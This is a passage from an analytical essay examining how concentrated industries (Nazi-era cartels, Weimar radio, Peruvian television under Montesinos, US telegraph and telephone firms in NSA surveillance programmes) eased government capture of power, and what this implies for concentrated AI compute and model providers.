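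The government could also work through large companies. IG Farben had 120,000 employees and owned newspapers. On 1 May 1933 its managers lined up workers at its plants to hear Nazi speeches. From August, Krupp required all its workers to give the Nazi salute and dismissed those who refused. The party did not yet fully control the civil service or the army, but a few managers could carry out its policies across whole industries, including the removal of Jews from senior positions.

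This arrangement continued after the dictatorship was complete. The head of IG Farben held the government title of National Deputy for Chemicals, and the chairman of the coal cartels' coordinating body ran the coal industry from the offices of the Ruhr coal syndicate. A US War Department study concluded that the Nazis never built an economic administration of their own and would have been "helpless" without the firms' bureaucracy.

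That finding could support the opposite argument. If the government could not run industry without these companies, their managers should have had a great deal of bargaining power, as Galbraith's idea of countervailing power would suggest. IG Farben's managers did hesitate at first because they worried that a close association with the Nazis would harm the company's business abroad, and by Crane's account they did not fully accept the alliance until the mid-1930s. But they had already given the party 400,000 Reichsmarks in February 1933, and there is little sign in Crane's evidence that they used their position to restrain the government. They seem to have used it mainly to obtain business, and rearmament gave them a strong reason to cooperate.

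The clearest evidence is about cartels. On 15 July 1933 the government issued two decrees. One gave the Minister of Economics central control over cancelling cartel agreements, and the other let him create compulsory cartels and force firms to join them. A decree of November 1936 made the cartels part of the state's administration. Official groups kept confidential registers of each cartel's members and duties, and reported any measures the cartels planned. The government controlled prices, raw materials and production through the cartels.

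A ministry that wants to direct an industry needs to know what each firm makes and needs a way to make every firm comply. A cartel that has set quotas for years already has this information and a procedure for dealing with its members, so the ministry could give instructions to one office and expect them to reach the whole industry. The decrees of July 1933 came well before Hitler had finished consolidating his power.

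Crane's point about national champions concerns the agreements that dominant German firms had with American companies to divide up markets and patents. The Nazi government used these agreements to slow American development of military products. IG Farben had such an agreement with Standard Oil on synthetic rubber, Siemens with Bendix on automatic pilots, and Krupp with General Electric on a hard metal for cutting tools. This may have helped Germany prepare for war, but it did not help Hitler get around parliament, the courts or the army.

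Crane also observes that power became more centralised inside the firms. In 1937 and 1938, IG Farben absorbed 46 subsidiaries that had been largely autonomous, cut the size of its board and moved most of its central committee's powers to the company's president. Board members could no longer see financial reports. In 1943, at Alfried Krupp's request, Hitler issued a special decree that put the Krupp company entirely under the family's control. Both changes came years after Hitler had become dictator, so they look more like results of his power than causes of it. Crane (2020), in *Democracy and Monopoly in Governments, Markets, and Firms*, suggests that power in markets, governments and firms may reinforce each other, but says he is very far from being able to make a strong empirical claim. Centralisation could still have made the firms easier to keep under control, since fewer people inside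 them could object.

### Small firms in large cartels

Many cartels consisted of small and medium-sized firms, sometimes scores of them. Crane therefore thinks the habit of collusion helped the Nazis more than the size of individual companies did.

The usual measures of market concentration don't account for control through a cartel. Fifty firms of equal size score 200 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, far below the level that concerns competition authorities. But if all fifty belong to a cartel that sets their prices and output, a government that controls the cartel can direct them much as it would direct a monopoly. A government could direct forty AI developers in a similar way if it controlled an industry body that decided how much compute each received.

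In Dal Bó's model of bribery, committee members are harder to bribe if they can make binding agreements with each other. German firms had thousands of binding agreements, but these covered prices and quotas, not joint resistance to the government, and after July 1933 the minister could cancel any he disliked. He could also force outsiders into a cartel, so an independent firm could not count on staying independent.

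The government's power to create cartels is also a problem for Crane's argument, because a government that could organise an industry by decree did not strictly need the existing cartels. Crane concedes that the Nazis could possibly have built the whole system from scratch, and claims only that the existing one greatly sped up their work. That is plausible, and speed mattered while the army and the president were still independent. But he does not compare industries that had strong cartels in 1933 with industries that had few or none. Evidence that the government took noticeably longer to control the industries without cartels would support his claim much better than the general history of the period does.

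### The case in American politics

The first people to study the question in detail were trying to break up German monopolies. In December 1945 the American military government set up a Decartelization Branch to do this, with 94 lawyers and investigators at its peak. The branch helped to dismantle IG Farben and identified 70 more firms and cartels as targets, but achieved little else. General Lucius Clay, the military governor, put economic recovery first and refused to break up makers of ball bearings and locomotives. The branch had effectively closed by 1949.

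Its reports supply much of Crane's evidence. Some business historians distrust these reports because opponents of monopoly wrote them with prosecutions in mind. Crane checks them against company histories where he can and gives other historians' views on the most disputed points, such as party funding before 1933.

The reports also influenced the Celler-Kefauver Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to strengthen American law against mergers. The act stopped companies from avoiding the old law by buying a competitor's assets instead of its shares, and it also covered mergers between companies that did not compete directly. Both sponsors warned Congress that concentrated industry had led to dictatorship in Germany. Crane (2018) describes in *Antitrust and Democracy* how this concern faded from American competition policy in the 1970s, as courts and agencies turned to the effects of mergers on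 prices and output.

In his 2018 book *The Curse of Bigness*, Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, revived the argument that Germany's monopolies helped Hitler. In a newspaper essay based on the book, Wu wrote that postwar observers had thought the monopolies essential to Hitler's consolidation of power. As support, he quoted a statement, which he attributed to Senator Harley Kilgore, that the monopolies had "brought Hitler to power". That statement is about how Hitler gained power, not how he consolidated it. Crane finds the same words in a report that Emanuel Celler read to Congress in 1949. The statement also gets the order of events wrong, because it describes monopolies that grew up under the Nazis and then put Hitler in office.

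Stapp's reply is mostly about how Hitler came to office, and on that subject his argument is the stronger one. He cites Turner, Childers, Ullrich and others to show that most leading industrialists ignored or opposed Hitler until January 1933. He also notes that employees and others connected with large American technology companies gave far more to Hillary Clinton than to Donald Trump in 2016, which also concerns who helps a candidate win. He concedes that there is "some evidence" that industrial concentration helped Hitler consolidate power after his appointment. He treats this as a minor point, although it is the part of the German case most relevant to capture.

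The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Stapp quotes, objects that war, civil war, scapegoating and deflation explain dictatorship better than monopoly does. He asks how the apparent effect of industrial concentration would change if the comparison included Russia, China, Cuba, North Korea, Albania and Cambodia. These countries show that a dictatorship can arise without anything like IG Farben, but testing whether the cartels made Hitler's task easier would require comparing similar governments that faced more and less concentrated industries.

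Crane's position changed during this debate. In 2018 he called IG Farben the German company "most squarely responsible for Hitler's rise to power". In his 2020 law-review article *Fascism and Monopoly*, he concluded that big business mostly did not support Hitler before 1933, and that concentration helped Hitler seize and consolidate total power afterwards.

Crane has been more consistent about the remedy. Wu wants stronger laws against monopoly, but Crane argues that ordinary American antitrust law would have been enough, because it already prohibits most of the conduct that concentrated German industry. In a passage that Stapp quotes, Crane says that a law designed only to protect consumers would plainly have prevented IG Farben's dominance. Competing firms formed IG Farben through cartels and then a merger, both of which modern authorities would probably have stopped.

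This conclusion does not easily apply to AI. Companies can also become dominant by building more than their competitors, as Google has done with much of its AI compute, and a ban on cartels and mergers does little to prevent that. In Germany, antitrust law would also have had to prevent concentration before 1933, because afterwards the government enforcing it would have been the same one that was creating compulsory cartels.

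Stapp adds that governments can also use antitrust powers to control companies. As a candidate in 2016, Trump promised to block AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, which owned CNN, and his Justice Department later sued to stop it. Stapp worries that Trump's hostility to CNN's coverage was part of the motive. If officials have wide discretion over which companies to break up, they can threaten companies that refuse to cooperate and spare those that comply.

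## Broadcasting in Weimar Germany and in Fujimori's Peru

Studies of broadcasting come closer to measuring how much control of an industry helped a government, and what that control cost, than the history of the German cartels, which gives no figure for either. For Germany, economists estimated how radio changed the Nazi vote before and after Hitler's government controlled the stations. For Peru, they added up the bribes that an intelligence chief paid to television owners and compared them with what he paid judges and politicians.

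### How German radio came under central control

Regular German broadcasting began in Berlin in 1923 with Funk-Stunde, and eight more regional companies joined it within a year. According to *Die angenehmsten Dinge hören*, an article on early radio from the Schirn, a Frankfurt art museum, private investors supplied much of the money, but the state took a compulsory majority share. Radio was supposed to be neutral entertainment, and the Ministry of the Interior feared that subversives would misuse it and that competing parties would use it to divide a fragile country.

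In 1925 the regional companies joined under an umbrella company, the Reichs-Rundfunk-Gesellschaft. The Post Ministry held a majority of its votes, according to *Die Richtlinien für die Neuordnung des Rundfunks*, German History in Documents and Images' introduction to the 1932 radio guidelines. National rules followed in 1926, which the Schirn article describes as a control system with several layers. Political programmes had to pass these controls, so most stations left politics out.

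Germany formally had nine regional broadcasters making their own programmes, but the state was the majority owner of all of them, so a government that wanted to instruct them had to deal only with the state itself. In the press model, all nine would count as a single outlet that the government did not have to pay.

Franz von Papen became chancellor in June 1932, leading a minority cabinet that relied on President Hindenburg instead of parliament. In July his government issued new guidelines for radio that reflected its nationalist and conservative politics. To end the parties' direct influence, it also abolished the committees that supervised political programmes. Contemporaries called this depoliticisation. In November Papen centralised and nationalised the system, which finally made radio an organ of the state, according to German History in Documents and Images. His cabinet left office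 on 3 December, eight weeks before Hitler became chancellor.

Democratic governments therefore built only part of the system that Hitler inherited. Cabinets answerable to parliament gave the state its majority shareholding and set up the political controls, largely to protect the republic. Papen, who had no parliamentary majority, then removed the committees that had given several parties a say. Neither step was part of a Nazi plan, but together they left Hitler with no station owners to buy or threaten. The Propaganda Ministry, which took over the umbrella company, was created on 13 March 1933, eight days after the last competitive election, so the pro-Nazi broadcasts of that campaign went out through the system Papen had left.

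Germany's newspapers offer a rough comparison with its broadcasting. The country had several thousand newspapers in 1933, and the Nazi party owned only a small share. The government shut down the Communist and Social Democratic papers within months, but it did not pass a law making all editors answerable to the state until October. This fits the claim that many owners slow a government down. But the newspapers also had no state shareholder, so the comparison can't show whether the number or the type of owners made the difference.

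### What radio did to the Nazi vote

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) estimated how these broadcasts affected voters. Comparing places with many radio owners to places with few could have been misleading, because radio owners tended to be richer and to live in cities, and might have voted differently anyway.

They used the strength of the radio signal instead. Reception depended on the power of the nearest transmitter, its distance and the hills in between, so two otherwise similar districts could have different reception for reasons unrelated to politics. If the Nazi vote grew at different rates in the two districts, radio was a likely cause.

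The effect of radio on support for the Nazis reversed when the content of the broadcasts changed. This is evidence against the possibility that voters in districts with good reception disliked the Nazis for some reason unrelated to radio, since they should then have gone on disliking them in March 1933.

| Period | What radio carried | Effect of access to radio |
|---|---|---|
| Late Weimar years | Political news that favoured the government | Nazi support grew more slowly |
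| Campaign for the election of March 1933 | Pro-Nazi broadcasts | The earlier effect reversed, to the Nazis' benefit |
| Consolidation of the dictatorship | Nazi propaganda | More people joined the Nazi party |
| Established dictatorship | Antisemitic propaganda | More antisemitic acts and denunciations of Jews, mainly where antisemitism had long been strong |

In places with little history of antisemitism, the propaganda had the opposite effect. It worked best on listeners who already partly agreed with it, and control of radio did not let the government persuade everyone.

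Nationally, the Nazis won 2.6% of the vote in May 1928, 18.3% in September 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932, so pro-government radio slowed the party's growth but did not come close to stopping it. Their share then fell to 33.1% in November 1932 and rose to 43.9% in March 1933. Radio and the crackdown after the Reichstag fire, which happened in the same few weeks, both contributed to that 11-point rise. Comparing districts, however, misses any effect that reached the whole country, because people without a radio could still hear a speech in a public place or read about it the next day.

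In *A Lesson From 1930s Germany*, the historian Heidi Tworek argues that radio helped the Nazis keep power but not take it. The voting results fit this well. Radio hurt the Nazis while they were out of office, and officials who wanted the state to control political news could reasonably have thought they were defending the republic. Within five weeks of Hitler's appointment, the same stations were helping him.

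This is good evidence for the third step of the claim about capture, that control of a supply helps a government escape limits on its power. It provides little evidence about the fourth step, because all the districts received broadcasts from one centrally controlled system and nobody can observe how Hitler would have done with nine independent radio companies.

### What Montesinos bought

In Peru the government had to deal with private owners. Alberto Fujimori, a political novice, won the presidency in 1990, during hyperinflation and a guerrilla war. In 1992 he closed Congress and suspended the constitution. After he won the 1995 election, Peru again had the outward forms of democracy, including opposition parties, courts and private media. His adviser Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the national intelligence service, bribed the people who were supposed to act as checks on the government.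 By 1998 his main goal was to secure Fujimori a third term, despite the constitution's term limit.

McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, reconstructed how much Montesinos paid in bribes, using the meetings he had filmed and the signed receipts he had demanded. The tapes proved that the people he bribed were guilty too, although he could not expose them without exposing himself. They also gave him the power to destroy Fujimori, who therefore could not dismiss him. Montesinos probably also kept records to remember what each of the more than 1,600 people he dealt with had promised.

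After the government fell, Peru's Congress collected more than 1,600 of the tapes and published transcripts covering 66 meetings. McMillan and Zoido combined these with receipts, testimony to congressional commissions and their own interviews. Their data cover 1998 to 2000.

| Group | Usual monthly bribe | Total per month | How many Montesinos needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 in the senior courts | About $250,000 | A majority of the Supreme Court, and friendly judges for sensitive cases |
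| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 | Ten more members of Congress for a majority |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the largest | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

The total for judges is a guess. Receipts account for only about $100,000 of it, and McMillan and Zoido estimated the rest for 26 judges who reportedly took bribes of unrecorded amounts. Even if the true total were twice as high, television would have cost several times more than the judges and politicians combined.

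Channel 4, which had the largest audience, received $1.5 million a month, and Channel 2 received $500,000. McMillan and Zoido write that Channel 5 got about as much as Channel 2, but they also list a $9 million contract for it, which would come to $1.5 million a month if it ran for six months like the other two contracts. The higher figure fits their total better.

Smaller channels cost the government much less. Channel 9 took $50,000 to dismiss two journalists, and the owner of Channel 13 dismissed a popular commentator in return for business help and favours from the courts. The owner of CCN, a cable news service, sold their shares in it to the Ministry of Defence for $2 million. The government already owned Channel 7.

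Montesinos also paid newspapers, though less. The director of *Expreso* received $1 million, supposedly to buy a controlling block of shares. One tabloid charged $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline and $500 for a short article.

Montesinos could not take a television owner to court for breaking an illegal agreement, so he designed the deals to be self-enforcing. Channel 2's contract let him review each day's news before it aired and barred the channel from mentioning candidates or political issues without his written approval. He paid at the start of each month, and the channel gave him a letter of credit for the same amount, which he would destroy once the channel had done what it promised. Monthly payments also gave the owner a reason to keep cooperating, which a single large bribe would not have done.

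Besides paying bribes, the Peruvian government gave media companies advertising money and help with their debts. Between 1997 and 1999 the state increased its spending on advertising by 52% and became the country's largest advertiser. Media companies that owed taxes could work off the debt by running government advertisements for free. When two of the channels owed a bank about $13 million, Montesinos persuaded the bank's managing director to refinance the loans and, in exchange, solved a tax problem for him.

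### Why television cost the most

Television owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars a month might not have interested them. McMillan and Zoido accept this as part of the explanation, but note that the channels were heavily in debt, which is reportedly why their owners were willing to take bribes at all. Financially secure owners might have demanded even larger bribes.

"How to Subvert Democracy: Montesinos in Peru" puts more weight on bargaining power. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000 and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change parties and five more to stay in their parties as informants. There were 69 opposition members, so anyone who asked for too much was easy to replace. He also bought two more votes than he needed, so that no single member could threaten the majority by backing out, much as in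 committee models of bribery.

Judges were in a similarly weak position. Montesinos needed only three of the five judges on a Supreme Court case to control the ruling, and in the lower courts he had some power to choose who heard a case. By 1997 the government had also moved 73% of the judiciary to provisional posts, and it could dismiss provisional judges.

Television owners were harder to replace. As in the press model, Montesinos needed every major channel, so each owner kept bargaining power no matter how many other channels Montesinos had already bought.

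McMillan and Zoido's other explanation is that television helps citizens coordinate. They can remove a government that breaks the rules only if many of them act together, and each is unlikely to act without expecting others to do so. People who watch a television broadcast learn what the government has done and that everyone else knows too. Honest judges and opposition politicians also depend on television, because they can do little if nobody hears them.

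McMillan and Zoido express this with a function V(M, J), the value to Montesinos of controlling the media (M) and the judiciary (J), where 1 means control and 0 means none. They argue that V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, while V(0, 1) = 0. Controlling television is valuable by itself and more valuable when combined with control of the courts. Controlling the courts alone is worth nothing, because exposure could still bring the government down.

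Both explanations predict a high price, so the price alone can't show which matters more. The price also reflects Montesinos's beliefs about which outlets mattered. He told associates that he did not care about the newspaper *El Comercio*, which had a print run of 80,000, but worried about Channel 4, which reached two million people. McMillan and Zoido did not measure how many votes the bought coverage changed, so their study and Adena and colleagues' have opposite strengths and weaknesses.

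The prices also differ from those in the simplest press model, where every outlet costs the same. In Peru they rose with audience size. The smallest channels cost very little, so extra channels would have protected Peru only if many people had watched them.

Montesinos's bookkeeper said that $8 million to $9 million a month was flowing into the intelligence service in 2000. The bribes in the table left about $4.5 million to $5.5 million of that, enough for around ten more channels at Channel 2's price. Some of the remainder went to other operations or into Montesinos's own accounts, so he could probably have afforded fewer than ten. This rough calculation suggests that two or three more private owners would have made capture more expensive but still affordable.

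### The owner who refused

Channel 2 had not always cooperated. In 1997 its majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, broadcast reports on torture within the intelligence service and on Montesinos's unexplained income. Ivcher later said he had turned down an offer of $19 million for a government veto over his news programmes. The Interior Ministry then cancelled his Peruvian citizenship, and the law barred foreigners from owning television channels. A compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders who were friendlier to Montesinos.

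The government could therefore seize a channel when it failed to buy one, but it faced political consequences for doing so. Crowds demonstrated in Lima, Peru's Catholic bishops condemned the decision, and the US House of Representatives passed a resolution against it. Fujimori withdrew Peru from the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights after the court held a hearing on the case. McMillan and Zoido conclude that these consequences gave the other television owners some bargaining power.

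Seizing the channel did not end the payments either, because its new owners were more cooperative but still expected money. By late 1999 Montesinos was paying them $500,000 a month, and he had spent another $3 million on a capital increase that gave him 27% of the shares.

### Channel N and the fall of Fujimori

Montesinos left one private television channel alone, the cable news channel Channel N. Most Peruvians could not afford it, and it had only tens of thousands of subscribers. Its owner was *El Comercio*, a financially sound newspaper that one family had controlled since 1898 and that had a reputation to protect. Montesinos may have thought the channel was too small to matter, or he may have known that its owners would refuse a bribe.

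On 14 September 2000, an opposition congressman showed reporters a tape of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to join Fujimori's side. Montesinos's bookkeeper had taken the tape from his office. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down and reminded them that they would fall with him. Channel N showed the tape repeatedly. Activists put up large screens in the streets so that people without cable could watch, and the other channels soon broadcast it too. Fujimori later fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

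McMillan and Zoido suggest that the larger channels stopped keeping the secret because too many people already knew it. A bribed channel can't hide what is already public, and it looks foolish if it tries. In this way, a channel with a tiny audience undid an arrangement that had cost millions of dollars a month.

But Channel N's broadcast was only one cause of the government's fall. Economic growth had averaged just 1.2% a year since 1998. The election in May, which many people considered rigged, had united the opposition and brought protesters into the streets. The tape was also far more convincing than the accusations independent newspapers had printed for years, because viewers could watch the money change hands.

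An earlier broadcast on the same channel supports this caution. Montesinos once boasted that a press conference by an opposition presidential candidate had "never existed" because no television channel had shown it. Channel N had shown it, and nothing happened. In Ukraine, recordings released in 2000 caught President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate voting. The government controlled the newspapers and television, but transcripts appeared on the internet. Thousands of people protested, but Kuchma stayed in office.

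The public might have learned of the tape even without Channel N. The opposition had shown it to reporters, and at least two independent newspapers were ready to write about it. But the newspapers could only describe it, and Montesinos was used to answering printed accusations with denials and smears. Within days, Channel N's broadcast of the tape had probably made the scandal impossible for him to dispute.

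### Comparing the two with AI supply

The number of private owners mattered in Peru, where Montesinos had to pay every major channel and could meet their owners every day, but it hardly mattered in Germany, because the state had already taken a majority share. Judged by the number of companies, German radio, with nine broadcasters, would have seemed harder to capture than Peruvian television. A government with a majority stake in most of a country's AI compute would be in much the same position as the German one, however many companies ran the data centres.

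AI supply is owned more like Peruvian television than like Weimar radio. A few private companies hold most of the compute, and some of them have debts, tax disputes or government contracts that officials could use against them. A government could also use rules on foreign ownership to remove an uncooperative investor, as Fujimori's did with Ivcher.

Channel N is a less reliable guide to AI. Once it had the tape, it could show it to any number of viewers at almost no extra cost, and a crowd could watch on a single screen in the street. An independent AI company could serve only as many users as its chips allowed, so it could not easily serve a whole political movement that four larger companies had all agreed to cut off.

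Television also gives the same pictures to everyone at once, whereas an AI model answers each user separately. If four companies altered their models to avoid mentioning a scandal and a fifth did not, the fifth company's users might learn about the scandal without knowing how many other people had. The common knowledge that McMillan and Zoido consider important would have to come from somewhere else, such as a journalist who compared the models' answers and published the differences. The government would also have trouble checking whether companies had obeyed it. Montesinos could check a channel by watching the evening news, but nobody can read all of a model's answers.

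The largest difference is that Montesinos mainly wanted silence, so one independent channel could hurt him. One supplier's refusal would matter much less to a government that wanted AI to search tax records or track protesters.

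## American telegraph, telephone and steel companies

For thirty years, three companies gave American intelligence officials copies of international telegrams. Both sides say the companies were not paid, whereas Montesinos paid television owners millions of dollars a month. The American history shows how officials in a democracy approached the owners of concentrated industries, and what happened when those owners agreed, refused or sued. It can't show a dictatorship taking over an industry, because the United States kept its elections and independent courts throughout.

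### Project SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, military censors could read every international message that entered or left the United States. In August 1945 the Army Signal Security Agency wanted to keep seeing foreign traffic after the censorship ended, so it asked the telegraph companies for access. ITT, RCA and Western Union carried most of this traffic. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into American intelligence agencies that reported in 1976, reconstructed the request from army memoranda.

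Two army representatives left for New York on 18 August. An official at ITT "very definitely and finally refused" to help. A vice president of Western Union agreed to help unless the Attorney General ruled the copying illegal. On 21 August the representatives returned to ITT and suggested to a vice president that his company would not want to be the only one refusing. He took the matter to ITT's president, who agreed the same day on the same condition as Western Union. RCA's president was also willing, but wanted to hear from the Attorney General first.

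In Besley and Prat's press model, an outlet has more reason to hold out once its competitors have agreed to keep quiet. ITT instead became more willing to comply when others did. Its customers knew nothing about the request, so refusing would have won it no business and would have made it the only company to disappoint the army. With only three companies in the industry, one or two acceptances were also enough to make ITT look like the exception.

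The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 forbade anyone handling a message to disclose its contents, and the executives also feared that the telegraph workers' union would find out and report them. ITT and Western Union nevertheless started by 1 September, and RCA by 9 October. The Church Committee found no evidence that the Attorney General had given the assurance they wanted.

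In 1947 the companies asked for assurances again, this time from the President as well. Defense Secretary James Forrestal told ITT and RCA, on President Truman's behalf, that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The next year he tried to get Congress to relax section 605. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the change, though not unanimously, and the Defense Department dropped it rather than have the full Senate debate it. Forrestal's successor repeated the assurances in 1949. The companies kept supplying telegrams even though Congress never passed a law to protect them.

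RCA and ITT handed over nearly all their international traffic. Western Union supplied much less, mainly telegrams to one country. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, took over the project in 1952. At first it received so much paper tape and microfilm that staff could hardly have picked out messages by their content. When RCA and ITT moved to magnetic tape in the 1960s, the NSA could search the tapes electronically for the names on its "watch list". From 1967 that list included Americans active in the anti-war and civil rights movements, and by 1973 the FBI alone had submitted more than 600 names of people and organisations. In the project's last few years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

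A new storage medium therefore made it useful to turn a foreign intelligence arrangement on domestic critics, without anyone having to ask the companies for anything new. The NSA employees who dealt with the companies testified that they were never asked what the agency did with the telegrams. An AI company that gives a government access to its models or its customers' records could similarly lose track of how officials use that access, especially after the people who made the agreement have left.

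In 1968 a vice president at Western Union's international business came across the NSA's microfilm machine in the transmission room, and the company's president told his staff to find out who owned it. The NSA's courier replied that he was from the Department of Defense and did not know the basis for the arrangement. The company stopped allowing the copying in 1972, after its managers discovered it again, but RCA and ITT continued to allow it.

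Having so few companies also helped to keep the secret. According to a 1946 army letter, two or three people in each company knew about the project. If nine people knew in all, and each had a 1% chance of exposing it in any year, the chance of exposure would be about 9% a year. With thirty companies and ninety people who knew, it would be about 60%. The real risk would have been higher in both cases, because couriers and NSA staff also knew something, but each extra company would still have added to it.

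Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK on 15 May 1975. The NSA later explained that the telegrams were no longer valuable and that the risk of exposure had increased, which is believable because Congress had begun investigating the agency that year. Britt Snider, who recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* how he uncovered the project as a lawyer for the Church Committee, recommended keeping the companies' names secret because they had acted out of patriotism and exposure would discourage others from cooperating. The committee published the names over his and President Ford's objections, and customers sued. Snider, who later became the CIA's inspector general, writes that companies kept working with intelligence agencies, but with written agreements and more lawyers.

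### The telephone companies after 2001

On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect certain communications without the orders it normally needed from a special surveillance court. The programme covered the content of calls and emails with at least one end abroad, as well as metadata (records of who had contacted whom). The *NSA IG Report*, a 2009 working draft by the agency's Inspector General that later leaked, describes the NSA's dealings with seven companies, identified only by letter.

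| Company | What it had, or what the NSA wanted | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A | 39% of international calls | Agreed within days |
| B | 28% of international calls | Agreed within days |
| C | 14% of international calls | Agreed within days |
| D | Internet communications | Gave a limited amount of email in 2003 |
| E | Call records for the 2002 Winter Olympics | Chief executive agreed, but general counsel later declined |
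| F | Content of emails | Chief executive agreed, but the company stayed out over its legal liability |
| G | Not stated | Wanted outside legal advice, so the NSA dropped the request |

The first three companies gave the NSA access to about 81% of calls into and out of the United States. Their shares alone add about 2,500 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, well above the level at which American authorities call a market highly concentrated.

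Companies A and B had offered to help before the President signed anything. NSA staff then met each of the three companies separately, and officially none knew that the others had agreed. This was the opposite of the tactic that worked on ITT, but the companies needed little persuading so soon after the attacks. They had also been supplying the NSA with calls for years under other legal authorities. Those arrangements may explain why the draft dates the first calls supplied by A and B to 6 October, two days before NSA staff were told to approach them.

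Company G's case is the best evidence in these episodes that the number of suppliers matters. When its general counsel asked to consult an outside lawyer, the NSA decided that the company's help didn't justify the risk of telling one more person. Each extra company in a secret programme adds some risk of exposure, however little traffic it carries. If thirty companies had each carried 2.7% of international calls, the NSA would have needed all thirty to reach 81%, and it might have judged many of them not worth approaching.

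People in government could also leak the secret. By January 2007 the NSA had cleared more than 3,000 government officials, judges and members of Congress to know about the programme, nearly two thirds of them its own staff. The New York Times had already revealed part of it in December 2005. Concentrated supply means fewer outsiders know, but a programme that needs thousands of officials is still hard to hide.

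### What is known about Qwest

In May 2006 USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had given the NSA records of their customers' domestic calls, and that Qwest had refused. EFF, a digital rights organisation, quoted the newspaper as reporting that Qwest's chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, was troubled by the NSA's claim that it needed no court order. Qwest was the fourth-largest local telephone company, with 15 million customers, mostly in the western states.

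Michigan Public's *Phone Companies Distance Themselves from NSA* (2006) reports that Verizon and BellSouth denied supplying the records, while AT&T said it had an obligation to assist the government. RCR Wireless News' *Verizon denies working with NSA* adds that Verizon would not say whether its denial covered MCI, a long-distance company it had bought that January.

Nacchio's lawyer confirmed the refusal in a statement reported by the Associated Press (2006). He said that the government had approached Qwest in autumn 2001 without a warrant or the surveillance court's approval, and that Nacchio had concluded the request violated privacy law. According to the Sun Journal, the lawyer also said the requests continued until Nacchio left in June 2002.

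The refusal therefore rests on the newspaper's unnamed sources and a statement from Nacchio's side. The Inspector General's draft may support it if Company E is Qwest, as emptywheel's *Olympic Fact-Checking of the NSA* presumes. But Company E's chief executive agreed to cooperate on 11 February 2002, when Nacchio still ran Qwest, and its general counsel eventually declined. The same blog post notes that the refusal conflicts with The Wall Street Journal's *New Details Show Broader NSA Surveillance Reach* (2013), in which officials said that Qwest had helped the FBI and the NSA monitor all emails and text messages around Salt Lake City during the 2002 Olympics. Qwest may have refused one request and accepted another.

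Nacchio's more serious allegations have less support. ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* reported his claim that the NSA first asked for customers' calling records on 27 February 2001, more than six months before the September 11 attacks, and punished his refusal by denying Qwest government contracts. He made the claim in court papers while fighting an insider-trading case, so he had a strong motive to make it. Testimony from another Qwest executive, James Payne, supports the refusal better than the retaliation. He told prosecutors that NSA officials kept raising a secret programme and "expressed disappointment" at the company's refusal, according to court documents quoted by Washington Merry-Go-Round (2013).

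No court tested the allegation. The judge kept it out of Nacchio's criminal trial, as Fierce Network's *Feds fight Nacchio info request* explains, and in a later civil case the head of American intelligence sought to block evidence about the contracts as state secrets. The available evidence can't establish that the allegation is true. If it is, the case is a clear example of a government using contracts to punish a company that would not cooperate.

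### Whether one refusal changed the programme

There is no sign that Company E's refusal slowed the programme. The NSA already had access to most international calls through the three largest carriers, and it had decided not to approach local telephone companies for them because those companies carried mainly domestic calls. The refusal was also secret until 2006, so it could not alert customers or Congress while the programme was growing. Channel N in Peru was also tiny, but it mattered because it broadcast what it knew.

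This kind of surveillance doesn't require every telephone company to cooperate, but one company can't provide full coverage because each holds only its own customers' calls. A refusal therefore reduces coverage by that company's share. Losing Company C would have reduced coverage from 81% to 67%, and losing Company A would have reduced it to 42%. The same would apply to a government that wanted to read what people type into AI models, because each provider holds its own users' conversations. One compliant company could supply the model to analyse those conversations, but the government would still need the other providers to hand over their users' conversations.

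Companies that took part had somewhat more influence than those that stayed out. In June 2003 Company C asked for the Attorney General's written opinion that the programme was lawful, and received a letter directing it to comply. After the New York Times article, one provider said it would prefer to be compelled by a court to supply call records. In May 2006 the government obtained a court order that limited how many people could see the data and required more reporting to the Justice Department. Collection continued without a break, and the NSA kept essentially the same powers.

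The only long interruption that the Inspector General describes came from inside the government, when Justice Department lawyers concluded in March 2004 that the law prohibited the bulk collection of internet metadata. Bush withdrew his authorisation and the NSA stopped the collection on 26 March. In July the surveillance court issued an order that let the NSA start again but limited which data links it could use and who could see the results.

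Customers filed dozens of lawsuits against the telephone companies after the programme became public. In July 2008 Congress ended most of them with the FISA Amendments Act. The Act required courts to dismiss a suit if the Attorney General certified, among other possible grounds, that the company had acted on a written request stating that the President had authorised the programme and that it was lawful. The NSA had sent its partners 147 letters requesting help, and from the start these letters had cited the President's authority and the Attorney General's agreement. A judge could check the evidence for the certificate but did not have to decide whether the programme had been legal. A federal judge dismissed the suits in 2009.

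This was the kind of protection the telegraph companies had wanted sixty years earlier. It also weakened one of the few reasons a company had to refuse. Company F had stayed out because of the legal liability it would have risked, but Congress would probably have removed that liability if the company had taken part. A company that receives a similar request today has reason to expect that Congress will protect it too, particularly if all its large competitors have received the same letter.

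### Truman's seizure of the steel mills

The steel companies had no choice about cooperating. In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union was about to begin a nationwide strike. On 8 April President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's mills and keep them running. The industry was concentrated, and US Steel alone made about a third of the country's output. Sawyer left the companies' presidents in charge and told them to follow his instructions.

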